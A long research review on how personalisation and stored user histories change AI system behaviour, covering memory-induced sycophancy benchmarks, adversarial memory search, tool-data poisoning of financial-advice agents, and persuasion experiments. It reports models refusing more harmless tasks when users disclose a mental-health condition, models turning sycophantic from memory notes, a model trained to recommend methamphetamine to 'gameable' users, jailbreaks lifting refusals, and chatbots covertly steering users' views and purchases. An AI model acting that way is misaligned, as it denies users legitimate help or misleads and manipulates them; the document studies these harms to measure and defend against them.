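Subgroup analysis can't reveal harm to some members of a subgroup when benefits to other members offset it. Wu and colleagues compare two groups in which a drug raises survival by 60 percentage points. In the first group, the drug saves 80% of patients and kills the other 20%, while in the second it saves 60% and makes no difference to the rest.

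A tail measure is useful when there are too many traits to examine one at a time. In *Treatment Effect Risk*, Kallus (2022) uses the average effect on the worst-affected share of people, such as 10%, a measure known in finance as conditional value at risk. Since nobody can observe individual effects, Kallus ranks people by the average effect for others with the same traits. In the minority example, the worst-affected 10% lose 0.27 on average if the analyst knows the relevant trait, and appear to lose nothing otherwise. The true figure can be much worse than the one calculated from traits, but it can't be better.

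In the French counselling data, the change had a positive estimated effect overall, but this method found a group, making up 56% of job seekers, for whom the average effect was negative. The change did not necessarily harm everyone in that group. When the method used only four traits (age, leaving school early, African nationality and living in the Paris region), it found no significant risk.

Companies already use subgroup analysis to find problems. At Snap, Xie and colleagues traced a fall in one measure to the users who viewed the most snaps, and that finding led engineers to a performance fault. Another small change increased engagement in some countries and reduced it in others.

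But the more groups an analyst checks, the more false alarms they will get. Xie and colleagues simulated 30 groups with no real effect in any of them, and the usual 5% significance test flagged three. With 30 such tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. A false alarm wastes engineers' time and may lead a company to withhold an update from people who would benefit from it.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of groups. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Snap adopted for this purpose, instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, so it misses fewer real effects.

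Even the strict correction requires fewer extra users than one might expect. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given effect in a group, an analyst needs about twice as many users from that group when testing 30 groups as when testing only one, three times as many when testing 1,000, and five times as many when testing a million. Small groups may not have enough members. For larger groups, the main difficulty is having recorded the right trait. In one of the experiments by Williams and colleagues, that trait was whether the chatbot's notes on a user mentioned red things or blue things.

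## Why testing a fresh system misses what a long-term user meets

Publishing the result for every prompt instead of an average still misses harmful behaviour that appears only after a certain user history. One model that Williams and colleagues trained recommended methamphetamine only when its notes described a gameable user, so a test without notes would not produce that answer.

### Behaviour depends on the prompt and the history

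Let *f*(*q*, *h*) be the probability that a system replies harmfully to prompt *q* when it carries user history *h*. A standard benchmark takes *n* prompts and reports

(1/*n*) × [*f*(*q*₁, ∅) + *f*(*q*₂, ∅) + … + *f*(*q*ₙ, ∅)],

where ∅ is the empty history. Reporting each term separately would solve the problem of averaging, but every term would still contain ∅. A user with history *h* meets *f*(*q*, *h*), and adding more prompts gives a better estimate only of *f*(*q*, ∅).

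In the simplest chatbots with memory, the history is text. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write the input as [*M* ‖ *q*], meaning the software puts the stored memories *M* in front of the question *q*. A tester can change the history just by pasting in different memories. If the system also learns settings or weights for each user, these are part of *h* too, and the tester would have to reproduce them.

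An empty history is also unusual among regular users. In the study by Dash and colleagues, ChatGPT had stored memories about 65 of the 80 participants.

### Too many histories to try

Those 65 people had about 32 memory entries each. If each entry could take only two values, such as "has children" or "has no children", there would be 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible histories. Running a benchmark of 500 prompts on each would take about 2.1 trillion conversations, or 68 years at 1,000 conversations per second. Real entries can contain any text, so the number of possible histories is far larger.

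Testers don't need to try every history if a few common facts are enough to trigger the harm. If three independent facts each apply to half of users, all three appear together in one history in eight, so 100 randomly chosen histories would include about 12 examples. But two independent facts that each apply to 2% of users appear together in only one history in 2,500. A test with 100 histories would probably miss that combination, even though it would apply to 40,000 people at a service with 100 million users.

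Testers can still use random sampling to estimate an upper limit on how common a problem is. If they tested 1,000 randomly drawn user histories and found no failures, the 3/*n* rule would suggest that at most about 0.3% of users have a history that triggers one. But they would need real histories, and enough prompts for each to notice a failure.

Coverage matters only if *f*(*q*, *h*) is often very different from *f*(*q*, ∅). Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured this difference, mostly for sycophancy.

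### How stored beliefs change answers

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, started with 598 questions that had known answers, on science, medicine and everyday moral choices. For each question, a language model wrote a conversation in which a user expressed a plausible mistaken belief related to it. The researchers then asked five models the question alone, with the whole earlier conversation, or with only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) had extracted from that conversation.

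They looked at questions that the model answered correctly with no history, and counted how often it switched to the wrong answer that the user's belief favoured. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral choices |
|---|---|---|
| Question only, asked again | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Whole earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
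| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

With Mem0's notes, GPT-5.2 answered only 56% of the two-option moral questions correctly, while guessing would give 50%. The notes averaged just 47 tokens (a few dozen words) per moral question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the whole conversation to 40.2% with Mem0.

The notes did more damage than the full conversation, probably because they kept the user's opinion and dropped the objections to it. To test this, Bensal and colleagues varied how the assistant had responded to the user's mistake. When the assistant had disagreed with the user instead of supporting them, the rate for moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. When the user had then admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%.

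When the user had expressed a correct belief, the memory systems also led the model to fix 72–87% of the moral answers and 38–43% of the scientific answers it had first got wrong. So memory can make a model more or less accurate, depending on whether the user's belief is correct, and a benchmark without memory would show neither effect.

These rates apply when a user has stated a mistaken belief directly relevant to the next question, which must be rare in practice. One could also argue that a chatbot should respect a user's moral views, though the researchers used dilemmas on which most people agree.

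*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversation histories instead. For two weeks, 38 American students sent their ordinary questions to a study chatbot, averaging about 90 each. The researchers then gave several models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong.

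Without any history, this happened in 30% of replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36% from Claude Sonnet 4 and 73% from GPT 4.1 Mini. Adding a memory profile distilled from a student's conversations raised the rate by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini, 33 for Claude and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The full conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either.

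The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than what the profiles said about the student. Some models also became more agreeable after long conversations that had nothing to do with any user. Llama 4 Scout's rate rose by 15 points and Gemini's by 9. Part of the effect of a long history may therefore come from its length, which testers could easily check using any long text.

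Pulipaka and colleagues looked for histories that cause failures. One language model generated pairs of memories and questions, another scored how badly three target models handled them, and a search algorithm kept varying the pairs that caused the worst replies. They then checked the pairs on other models and had people review them for realism. The final benchmark has 200 cases that test for sycophancy, 200 that test whether irrelevant memories affect a reply, and 100 in which the model should use a memory.

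They tested 18 models and counted a case as failed if any of three replies failed. The median model failed 97% of the sycophancy cases and 53% of the irrelevant-memory cases. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 59% and 4%. The search selected cases that cause these failures, so the figures don't measure how often they happen to real users. But every model tested had harmful combinations of memories and questions that an automated search could find. Turning memory off substantially reduced the sycophancy failures, and swapping memories at random between cases cut the irrelevant-memory failures by a factor of 2 to 12.

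Hiding memories from the model can also keep it from using helpful ones. The researchers tried passing on only memories whose wording was similar enough to the question. As they made this filter stricter, the average sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14%, but the share of cases in which the model failed to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%.

GPT-5.1 barely changed in the study with students, while the closely related GPT-5.2 changed a lot in the other two. This may be largely because a typical student's history probably had little bearing on the ten dilemmas, whereas the other two studies used beliefs chosen to be relevant. If so, testing a random sample of histories could make a model look almost unaffected by memory even though particular histories change its answers sharply.

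### When a profile makes an agent more cautious

History can also make a model refuse more. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested this with AgentHarm, a benchmark in which AI agents use tools to carry out tasks with several steps. Each of the 176 tasks ran with three versions of the user's message:

- the task alone
- the task after a short profile, in which the user worked as a project coordinator and liked reading, films and occasional travel
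- the same profile with one more sentence, "I have a mental health condition."

A language model scored how fully the agent completed each task, from 0 to 100%. On harmful tasks, DeepSeek 3.2 scored 38.9% without a profile, 32.1% with the ordinary profile and 29.2% with the disclosure. The corresponding scores were 51.8%, 46.9% and 45.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, and 13.7%, 11.3% and 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Refusals generally rose. For these three models, the ordinary profile accounted for more than half of the total fall, so even details that seem irrelevant to safety can affect a safety score. The disclosure's additional effect was modest and often not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

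The agents also refused more of the harmless tasks when given a user profile. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of them without a profile, 38.1% with the ordinary profile and 46.0% with the disclosure. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 19.3%, 27.8% and 32.4%, respectively. If this pattern holds in real products, people who mention a mental health condition would get less help with legitimate tasks, and a benchmark run without profiles would understate the problem.

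The extra caution was also fragile. When Yildirim added a standard jailbreak (instructions meant to stop a model from refusing), DeepSeek 3.2 scored above 83% on harmful tasks with or without a profile, and Gemini 3 Pro scored higher with a profile (28%) than without one (23%).

It is unclear why the disclosure had an effect. The models may treat it as a sign of vulnerability, or a safety filter may react to the words. In a smaller test on three models, mentioning a physical disability or chronic illness didn't consistently have the same effect, so a tester can't assume that results for one sensitive fact apply to others. The profile was also part of the user's message, whereas a real product would retrieve it from memory.

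### Financial advice that scored well and didn't suit the client

Testing with a realistic history still isn't enough if the scoring doesn't account for who the user is. In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) studied financial-advice agents that kept a memory of each client's risk tolerance, goals, constraints and recent recommendations. They replayed real 23-step advisory dialogues with ten clients. At every step, the agent looked up market data and news, recommended three to five products from a small set of stocks, and updated its memory.

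The researchers ran each of seven models through every dialogue twice, using the same client messages so that they could compare the recommendations step by step. In the clean session, the agent's tools returned correct information. In the corrupted session, the tools reversed the 1-to-5 risk scores, so risky stocks looked safe and safe stocks looked risky. Tesla's score, for example, changed from 5 to 1. The researchers also altered figures such as volatility to match, added misleading headlines, and offered a high-risk fund with a displayed risk score of 1.

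They measured quality with NDCG, a standard score for ranked lists. An expert grade rel(*k*) for the product in position *k* counts for less further down the list:

DCG = Σ rel(*k*) / log₂(*k* + 1).

Dividing by the highest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1. The grades were the same for every client, and risky stocks such as Amazon had similar grades to safer ones such as Verizon. So replacing Verizon with Amazon would barely change the score, even for a client who wanted low risk.

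The researchers then calculated a safety-penalised score, which sets a product's grade to zero if its true risk exceeds the client's limit. If a list contains three products with the same top grade and the first is too risky, the ordinary score is still 1. The safety-penalised score is (0.63 + 0.50) / (1 + 0.63 + 0.50) = 0.53, provided enough suitable top-grade products were available.

| Model | Ordinary score, clean → corrupted | Safety-penalised score, clean → corrupted | Corrupted steps with an unsuitable product |
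|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.38 → 0.31 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.28 → 0.27 | 65% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.38 → 0.22 | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.44 → 0.33 | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 → 0.72 | 0.47 → 0.29 | 93% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.51 → 0.30 | 68% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.51 → 0.34 | 90% |

The ordinary score barely changed, and for four models it rose slightly. When Wu and colleagues compared the two sessions step by step, the agents kept an average of 99–125% of their ordinary score but only 51–74% of their safety-penalised score. A third score, which adjusted the grades to each client's risk profile without setting any to zero, also did not reveal the problem.

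The corruption worsened a problem that was already common in the clean sessions, where 46–78% of steps included an unsuitable product. That rate was high partly because the agents had few stocks to choose from and a single unsuitable product was enough for a step to count.

The study is weaker evidence that harm builds up over time. The advice changed because the information was false, and no agent was learning to raise a reward. Unsuitable products appeared at the first step for 69 of the 70 combinations of client and model, so a one-step test with the same false data and the safety-penalised score would have caught the problem. The longer sessions also showed that the agents didn't correct themselves over 23 steps.

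The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of memory, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. With false data but clean memory, unsuitable products appeared about as often as in the full attack. With corrupted memory alone, the recommendations differed from the clean session by 0.19, on a scale where 0 means identical lists. This is about half the difference in the full attack, but two clean runs of the same commercial model differed by 0.17 to 0.23, so the memory effect may be mostly chance.

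### What the laboratories test before release

Large AI laboratories now test long conversations as well as single prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes tests where another Claude model plays a user who tries to steer the conversation towards harm over several turns. The model responded safely to single prompts about suicide and self-harm 99.3% of the time, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of the longer conversations, with a margin of error of 14 points. With the standing instructions used on claude.ai, these figures rose to 100% and 94%.

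The single-prompt and conversation scores aren't directly comparable, because the prompts and scoring rules differ and one bad reply fails a whole conversation. If each of ten independent replies were safe 99.3% of the time, all ten would be safe in 93% of conversations. So length alone probably doesn't explain a fall to 60%, but harder prompts might. Staff who read the transcripts found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and Anthropic lists sticking to a judgement throughout a long conversation as an area for improvement.

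OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes similar tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, meant to find problems that emerge only in long exchanges. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users, so it released the model and promised to keep investigating the difference. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, so the tests may exaggerate the problem, but the live experiment could also have missed a harm confined to a few users.

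Neither company mentions stored memories in its description of these tests, though Anthropic says it evaluates Claude's memory separately. A long conversation is a different kind of history from the one a returning user brings. The experiment with Mem0 showed that a few notes from an earlier conversation can change a model's answers far more than the conversation itself.

Companies can also test with real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took a broadly representative sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had the new model write a new final reply to each. It then used automatic labels to estimate how often the new model would produce prohibited content. This avoids guessing which conversations people have, and a company could extend the test by including each user's memories.

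But an older model wrote all the earlier replies in those conversations. If the new model is slightly more flattering, people may confide in it more, and after six months its memories of them will differ from anything in the sample. Simulated users can respond to the new model's own replies, although they may not react as people do. If the system also learns from each person's ratings, the tester has to run that learning process too, because replaying old text would leave its learned settings unchanged.

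## How much personalisation adds to persuasion

A user's history can change what a chatbot says, which matters more if it also helps the chatbot change what the user believes or buys. Researchers usually study this with persuasion experiments, in which they ask people how much they agree with a statement, randomly assign them to different messages or chatbots, and then ask again. The effect of personalisation is the extra shift in agreement among people whose chatbot had information about them.

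In most of these experiments, the system received a few facts about each person before it wrote anything. In some it could also respond to what the person said or did during a conversation, and in one it could do so over eight weeks. Very few of the systems learned from each person's reactions what persuaded them, so the results are limited evidence about per-user optimisation.

### Facts given in advance

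In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. Early versions of ChatGPT wrote advertisements and political appeals for people with a certain personality or moral outlook, such as an iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". Participants rated the messages and filled in personality questionnaires. Of the 33 effects the researchers tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

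In most of these studies, participants rated messages written for different personalities, so a positive result could mean that a good match helps or that a bad match puts people off. The last study compared personalised advertisements with generic ones, using 297 people whose personalities the researchers already knew. People who first saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one, on a scale of up to $2,000. For Nike trainers, the difference was about $5 and not significant. Nobody had to pay. Across the studies, the effects on willingness to pay were weaker than those on ratings.

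Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested real political advertisements from Facebook on samples of 440 and 804 people. Participants rated an advertisement as more persuasive when its wording suited their level of openness to experience, though people can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, measured how the opinions of 900 people changed after they debated online for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with these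 facts than when it was a human without them.

That figure combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of the facts. Isolating the effect of the facts requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The original paper reported a significant difference (*P* = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) corrected a calculation error and revised the estimate to a 49% increase in the odds (*P* = 0.07), with a 95% interval from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. The experiment was therefore too small to show whether the facts helped GPT-4. Human opponents who had the facts did no better than those who didn't.

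*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested whether tailoring affects what people do with real money. Participants read six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities and could give away any part of a ten-cent bonus. Some posts were generic. Others addressed one of 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity, either the participant's own group or a deliberately wrong one. Personalisation increased donations in the second experiment (642 people) but not in the first (658 people), where posts tailored to the wrong group reduced them. This suggests that a chatbot with mistaken memories could persuade less well than one with no memories.

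Demographic facts may also be a poor basis for tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts found in an earlier experiment that using them to tailor political messages made the messages no more persuasive. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), they agreed with their critics that this result didn't rule out a benefit from personalisation by AI, and said it might be a lower bound on that benefit.

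### The largest test of a profile

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The studies included 76,977 British adults, enough to measure even a very small effect. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people about 9.4 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale.

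The researchers personalised some of the conversations in one of three ways:

- They put the person's initial opinion, and the reasons the person had written for it, into the model's instructions.
- They fine-tuned the model on earlier conversations that came with this information and nine further facts, such as age, party and trust in AI.
- They trained a reward model, a second model that predicts how far a reply will move someone, and gave it the same information. At each turn, it picked the most promising of 12 or 20 possible replies.

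Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), or about 5% of the total effect, and no method added more than one point in any study. Other changes had much larger effects. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Adding a reward model to openly available models had about the same effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

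However, the 0.43 points measure only the effect of adding a profile to a conversation. The models without profiles could still read everything the person wrote to them, and someone who explains why they oppose a policy soon reveals much of what the profile would have contained.

Of the methods in these studies, the reward model came closest to optimisation, but it learned from 56,283 conversations pooled across people. It could therefore learn what tends to persuade a 60-year-old Conservative voter, but not what had worked on a particular voter last week.

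Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, also trained models on pooled data. They gave 835 Americans texts on ten political issues and personalised every model-written text. GPT-4's texts changed opinions no more than a neutral text did, which shows that personalised texts can fail to persuade. Training a small model to imitate persuasive arguments made it more persuasive, but further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added almost nothing. The study can't show how much personalisation contributed, because it didn't test unpersonalised versions of the models' texts.

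### Adjusting during a conversation

A chatbot can respond to a person's objections, unlike an advertisement. Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with fixed 200-word messages written by the same models, and found that the conversations were 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. Some of this advantage may come from fitting each reply to the person. But the conversations also took longer and had room for more arguments, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from personalisation.

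A chatbot can also have a large effect on someone it knows nothing about beforehand. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people who often read e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue, a fifth of which had been randomly marked as sponsored. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, they said whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had promoted. The detection score below is the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

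| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine placed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade the user to pick them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade the user without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

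The large jump came when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people. All five models had similar effects. The warning and labels made no significant difference to what people chose. Telling the chatbot to hide its intentions made its persuasion less effective but also harder to notice.

The experiment gave clearer evidence that the chatbot steered people's choices than that it harmed them. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. The chatbot presumably used what people said about their tastes, but the experiment didn't include a chatbot that ignored this information for comparison. The chatbot also didn't remember anyone or learn from their purchases.

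In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot information that people hadn't chosen to share. Twenty-four participants wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion they held. In two of these, the model received figures after each turn for how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size had varied. It was told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals.

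Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the signals than when it didn't. Across all the conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the signals. They moved at least one point towards it in 25 of 47 conversations with signals and 12 of 46 without. After participants learned about the sensing, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer statistically significant. These conversations always came last, so tiredness or practice could also explain the change.

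These are large effects for a small change, but 24 people is too few for a precise estimate. The version without signals also lacked the instruction to infer the person's state and adapt to it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the signals. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the signals, with question marks in 68% of its replies instead of 92%. If the chatbot was more convincing because it was more assertive, a developer could get the same result without sensors. Giving the chatbot another person's signals would help show whether it responded to the individual.

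### Eight weeks of covert argument

All the experiments so far made people look at a persuasive message or talk to a chatbot about a subject the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own subjects. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. People who already used another chatbot could transfer their preferences from it.

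Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the system, and their trust in it rose slightly. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group of 1,422 people, the covert group, used a chatbot that argued against their existing view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone). The chatbot had secret instructions to do this only when the conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation and in one or two sentences. The other two groups used the same chatbot without these instructions. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else had a conversation about autumn.

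The table gives the results both in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's opinions normally differ, and in more familiar terms.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's side | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for payments of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

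The covert effect was barely significant on the planned one-sided test, and the one-point change in support was not significant. Weekly surveys showed no sign of an effect that built up over time.

The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the group. Overall, it mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

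Being in the covert group made people about 51 percentage points more likely to hear the chatbot argue its assigned side. If the chatbot affected only the people who heard that argument, its effect on them was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. This is twice the overall figure but only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so lack of exposure explains only part of the gap.

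The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. And the effect may have faded before the final survey. Among people who had a conversation that offered an opening within 24 hours of the survey, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14 standard deviations. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because people selected themselves into this group by what they talked about. If the estimates are right, exposure, timing and the weakness of the message each account for a factor of two or more in the tenfold gap.

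Hearing more arguments didn't clearly make people more persuaded. The researchers used conversations from the first four weeks to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to argue. In the covert group, the top third by this prediction heard 2.4 times as many arguments as the bottom third but were no more persuaded.

The same system could persuade people when they did discuss the subject. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to talk to it about social media. For a random half, it secretly argued that social media is good for mental health, and for the rest it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference fell to 0.10 three weeks later and had almost disappeared by the final survey, nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions.

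The short test therefore overstated the effect of ordinary use, because it guaranteed a long, focused conversation that most people would never have started. This gap should be smaller for subjects that people raise themselves. Everyone in the book experiment wanted a book, and anyone who talks to a therapy chatbot about gambling has already raised the subject. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because it fits into many conversations about work and money. There would have been even fewer chances for covert persuasion on subjects such as abortion, which came up in 0.04% of conversations.

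A company could also push harder than these researchers did, at some risk of losing users. Even with this restrained chatbot, the covert group was slightly more likely to say the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Training the model to persuade might have made it more effective even if it argued no more often.

The basic income experiment doesn't measure what personalisation adds, because all three groups had access to the same personal features. Its covert instructions differed between people only in which side to argue, and they stayed the same for eight weeks, whether or not the person's opinion had moved. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) does vary personalisation over time, using either a chatbot's memory or a survey.

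### Which people changed their minds most

Several studies looked for groups that were easier to persuade, but their results don't form a consistent profile. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who initially disagreed with the model's position moved 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all participants. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, these figures rose to 26.5 and 15.9. Opponents have more room to move, which may explain much of the difference.

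In the basic income experiment, the open conversation moved supporters of the policy by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22. The covert chatbot moved supporters less than opponents (0.022 against 0.057), probably because it had more openings to argue for the policy than against it. Its effect was larger among people who trusted the system than among those who didn't (0.060 against 0.021), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

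The trait that matters may depend on the method. Matz and colleagues got the most consistent results by tailoring to openness and extraversion, and none by tailoring to agreeableness. In the debates with GPT-4, the personalised version had a significant advantage over human opponents when people held weak or moderate opinions on the subject, but not when they held strong ones. Dalmiere and colleagues found that the effect of training a model depended on readers' initial attitudes.

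*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people were easier to persuade the less they enjoyed thinking hard, by 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation on a scale measuring that enjoyment. This was the only one of ten measures of susceptibility that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Knowing more about physics, logic or probability gave no protection, perhaps because the arguments were fluent and full of information.

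These are all differences between groups, which could hide a few people who changed a great deal. For example, the covert group's average shift would also be 0.034 standard deviations if 5% of its members moved by 0.68 standard deviations and the rest didn't move at all. A shift of 0.68 is almost twice the average effect of the open conversation. Nothing in the results suggests that the change was concentrated in a few people like this.

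### Would learning from reactions persuade more?

Per-user optimisation could still persuade people, even though the gains in these experiments were small. A profile helps only if it predicts which arguments will work on a person. A system that learns from the person's reactions could find those arguments even when the profile doesn't.

Suppose a chatbot can persuade with statistics or with stories. Half of people move 12 points after hearing statistics and 6 after stories, and the other half do the reverse. A chatbot that uses the same method on everyone moves people 9 points on average. If a profile identifies the better method for 57% of people, the average rises to 0.57 × 12 + 0.43 × 6 = 9.42 points. This gain of 0.42 points is almost exactly what Hackenburg and colleagues measured. A chatbot that could find each person's better method by trying both would approach an average of 12 points,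 a gain about seven times as large.

But the same measurement is consistent with people hardly differing in what persuades them. If the better method moves each person 9.43 points and the worse one 8.57, a perfect profile adds 0.43 points, and knowing more about each person would add nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims the models made explained about 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions, which gives this possibility some support. If most people respond to the same thing, one strategy for everyone will do nearly as well as a separate strategy for each person.

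To choose between these two accounts, researchers would have to test different arguments repeatedly on each person and see whether the same ones keep working for that person. A single conversation with each participant can't show this, however many participants there are.

A system that learns from each user also needs enough reactions from that user. In the covert group, the chatbot argued its assigned side in only about 1.2 conversations per person over eight weeks. The earlier example of a chatbot choosing between agreement and candour used 20 ratings from each user. A system trying to learn how to change each person's view of basic income would have had too few conversations to learn anything in that time. It would also have needed to know whether the person's opinion had changed, which people seldom tell a chatbot.

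A shopping assistant could make several suggestions a day and track which ones lead to a purchase. A chatbot that learns how to keep someone talking gets similarly frequent feedback. If per-user optimisation does make AI systems more persuasive, the effect should therefore appear in purchases and time spent well before it appears in political opinions.

There is no direct evidence yet that such learning persuades people strongly. The program in the choice game with two squares had learned its strategy from other people. The chatbot with heart-rate data reacted to each person within a conversation, but it was not rewarded for changing their mind and carried nothing over to the next conversation.

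*Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes an experiment that comes closer, though its aim is benign: getting people to exercise. At each step, Thompson sampling picks one of four types of message, using information such as how confident the person is about exercising. The experiment compares five ways of choosing and writing the messages, and collects the same information from everyone so that participants can't tell which one they were assigned. To show what learning about an individual adds, an experiment would need to compare a version that learns from each person separately with one that learns from everyone's pooled reactions, with the same messages available to both.

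## What recommender systems show about per-user optimisation

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or products each person sees. They have tailored these choices to people's clicks and viewing for well over a decade, so they offer a much longer record of per-user optimisation than chatbots do. TikTok's "For You" feed, for example, records how long a person watches each video and whether they like or share it, and uses this to choose the next one. More than a billion people use TikTok each month, and the feed starts inferring new users' interests before they have followed anyone.

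The reward is usually engagement, such as clicks, likes or viewing time. Recommenders have traditionally aimed for the next click, but companies including YouTube and Meta have also used reinforcement learning to raise engagement over longer periods. The same model may serve everyone, as it did in Yahoo's news box, and produce different results for each person based on their history.

### Models in which recommendations change tastes

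Several researchers have worked out what the incentive to change people's tastes would mean for recommenders.

Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, treat the problem as a bandit. In each round, the recommender offers a menu of *k* items and the person picks one. The chance of picking item *i* is its score divided by the total score of the menu:

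P(*i*) = *s*ᵢ(*v*) / Σ *s*ⱼ(*v*), summed over the items *j* on the menu.

The scores depend on *v*, the share of each item in the person's past choices. Suppose an item's score is 0.1 plus 0.9 times its share. Someone who has watched cooking and news equally often would pick cooking half the time when offered both. If they had instead watched eight cooking videos and two news videos, the scores would be 0.82 and 0.28, and they would pick cooking about 75% of the time.

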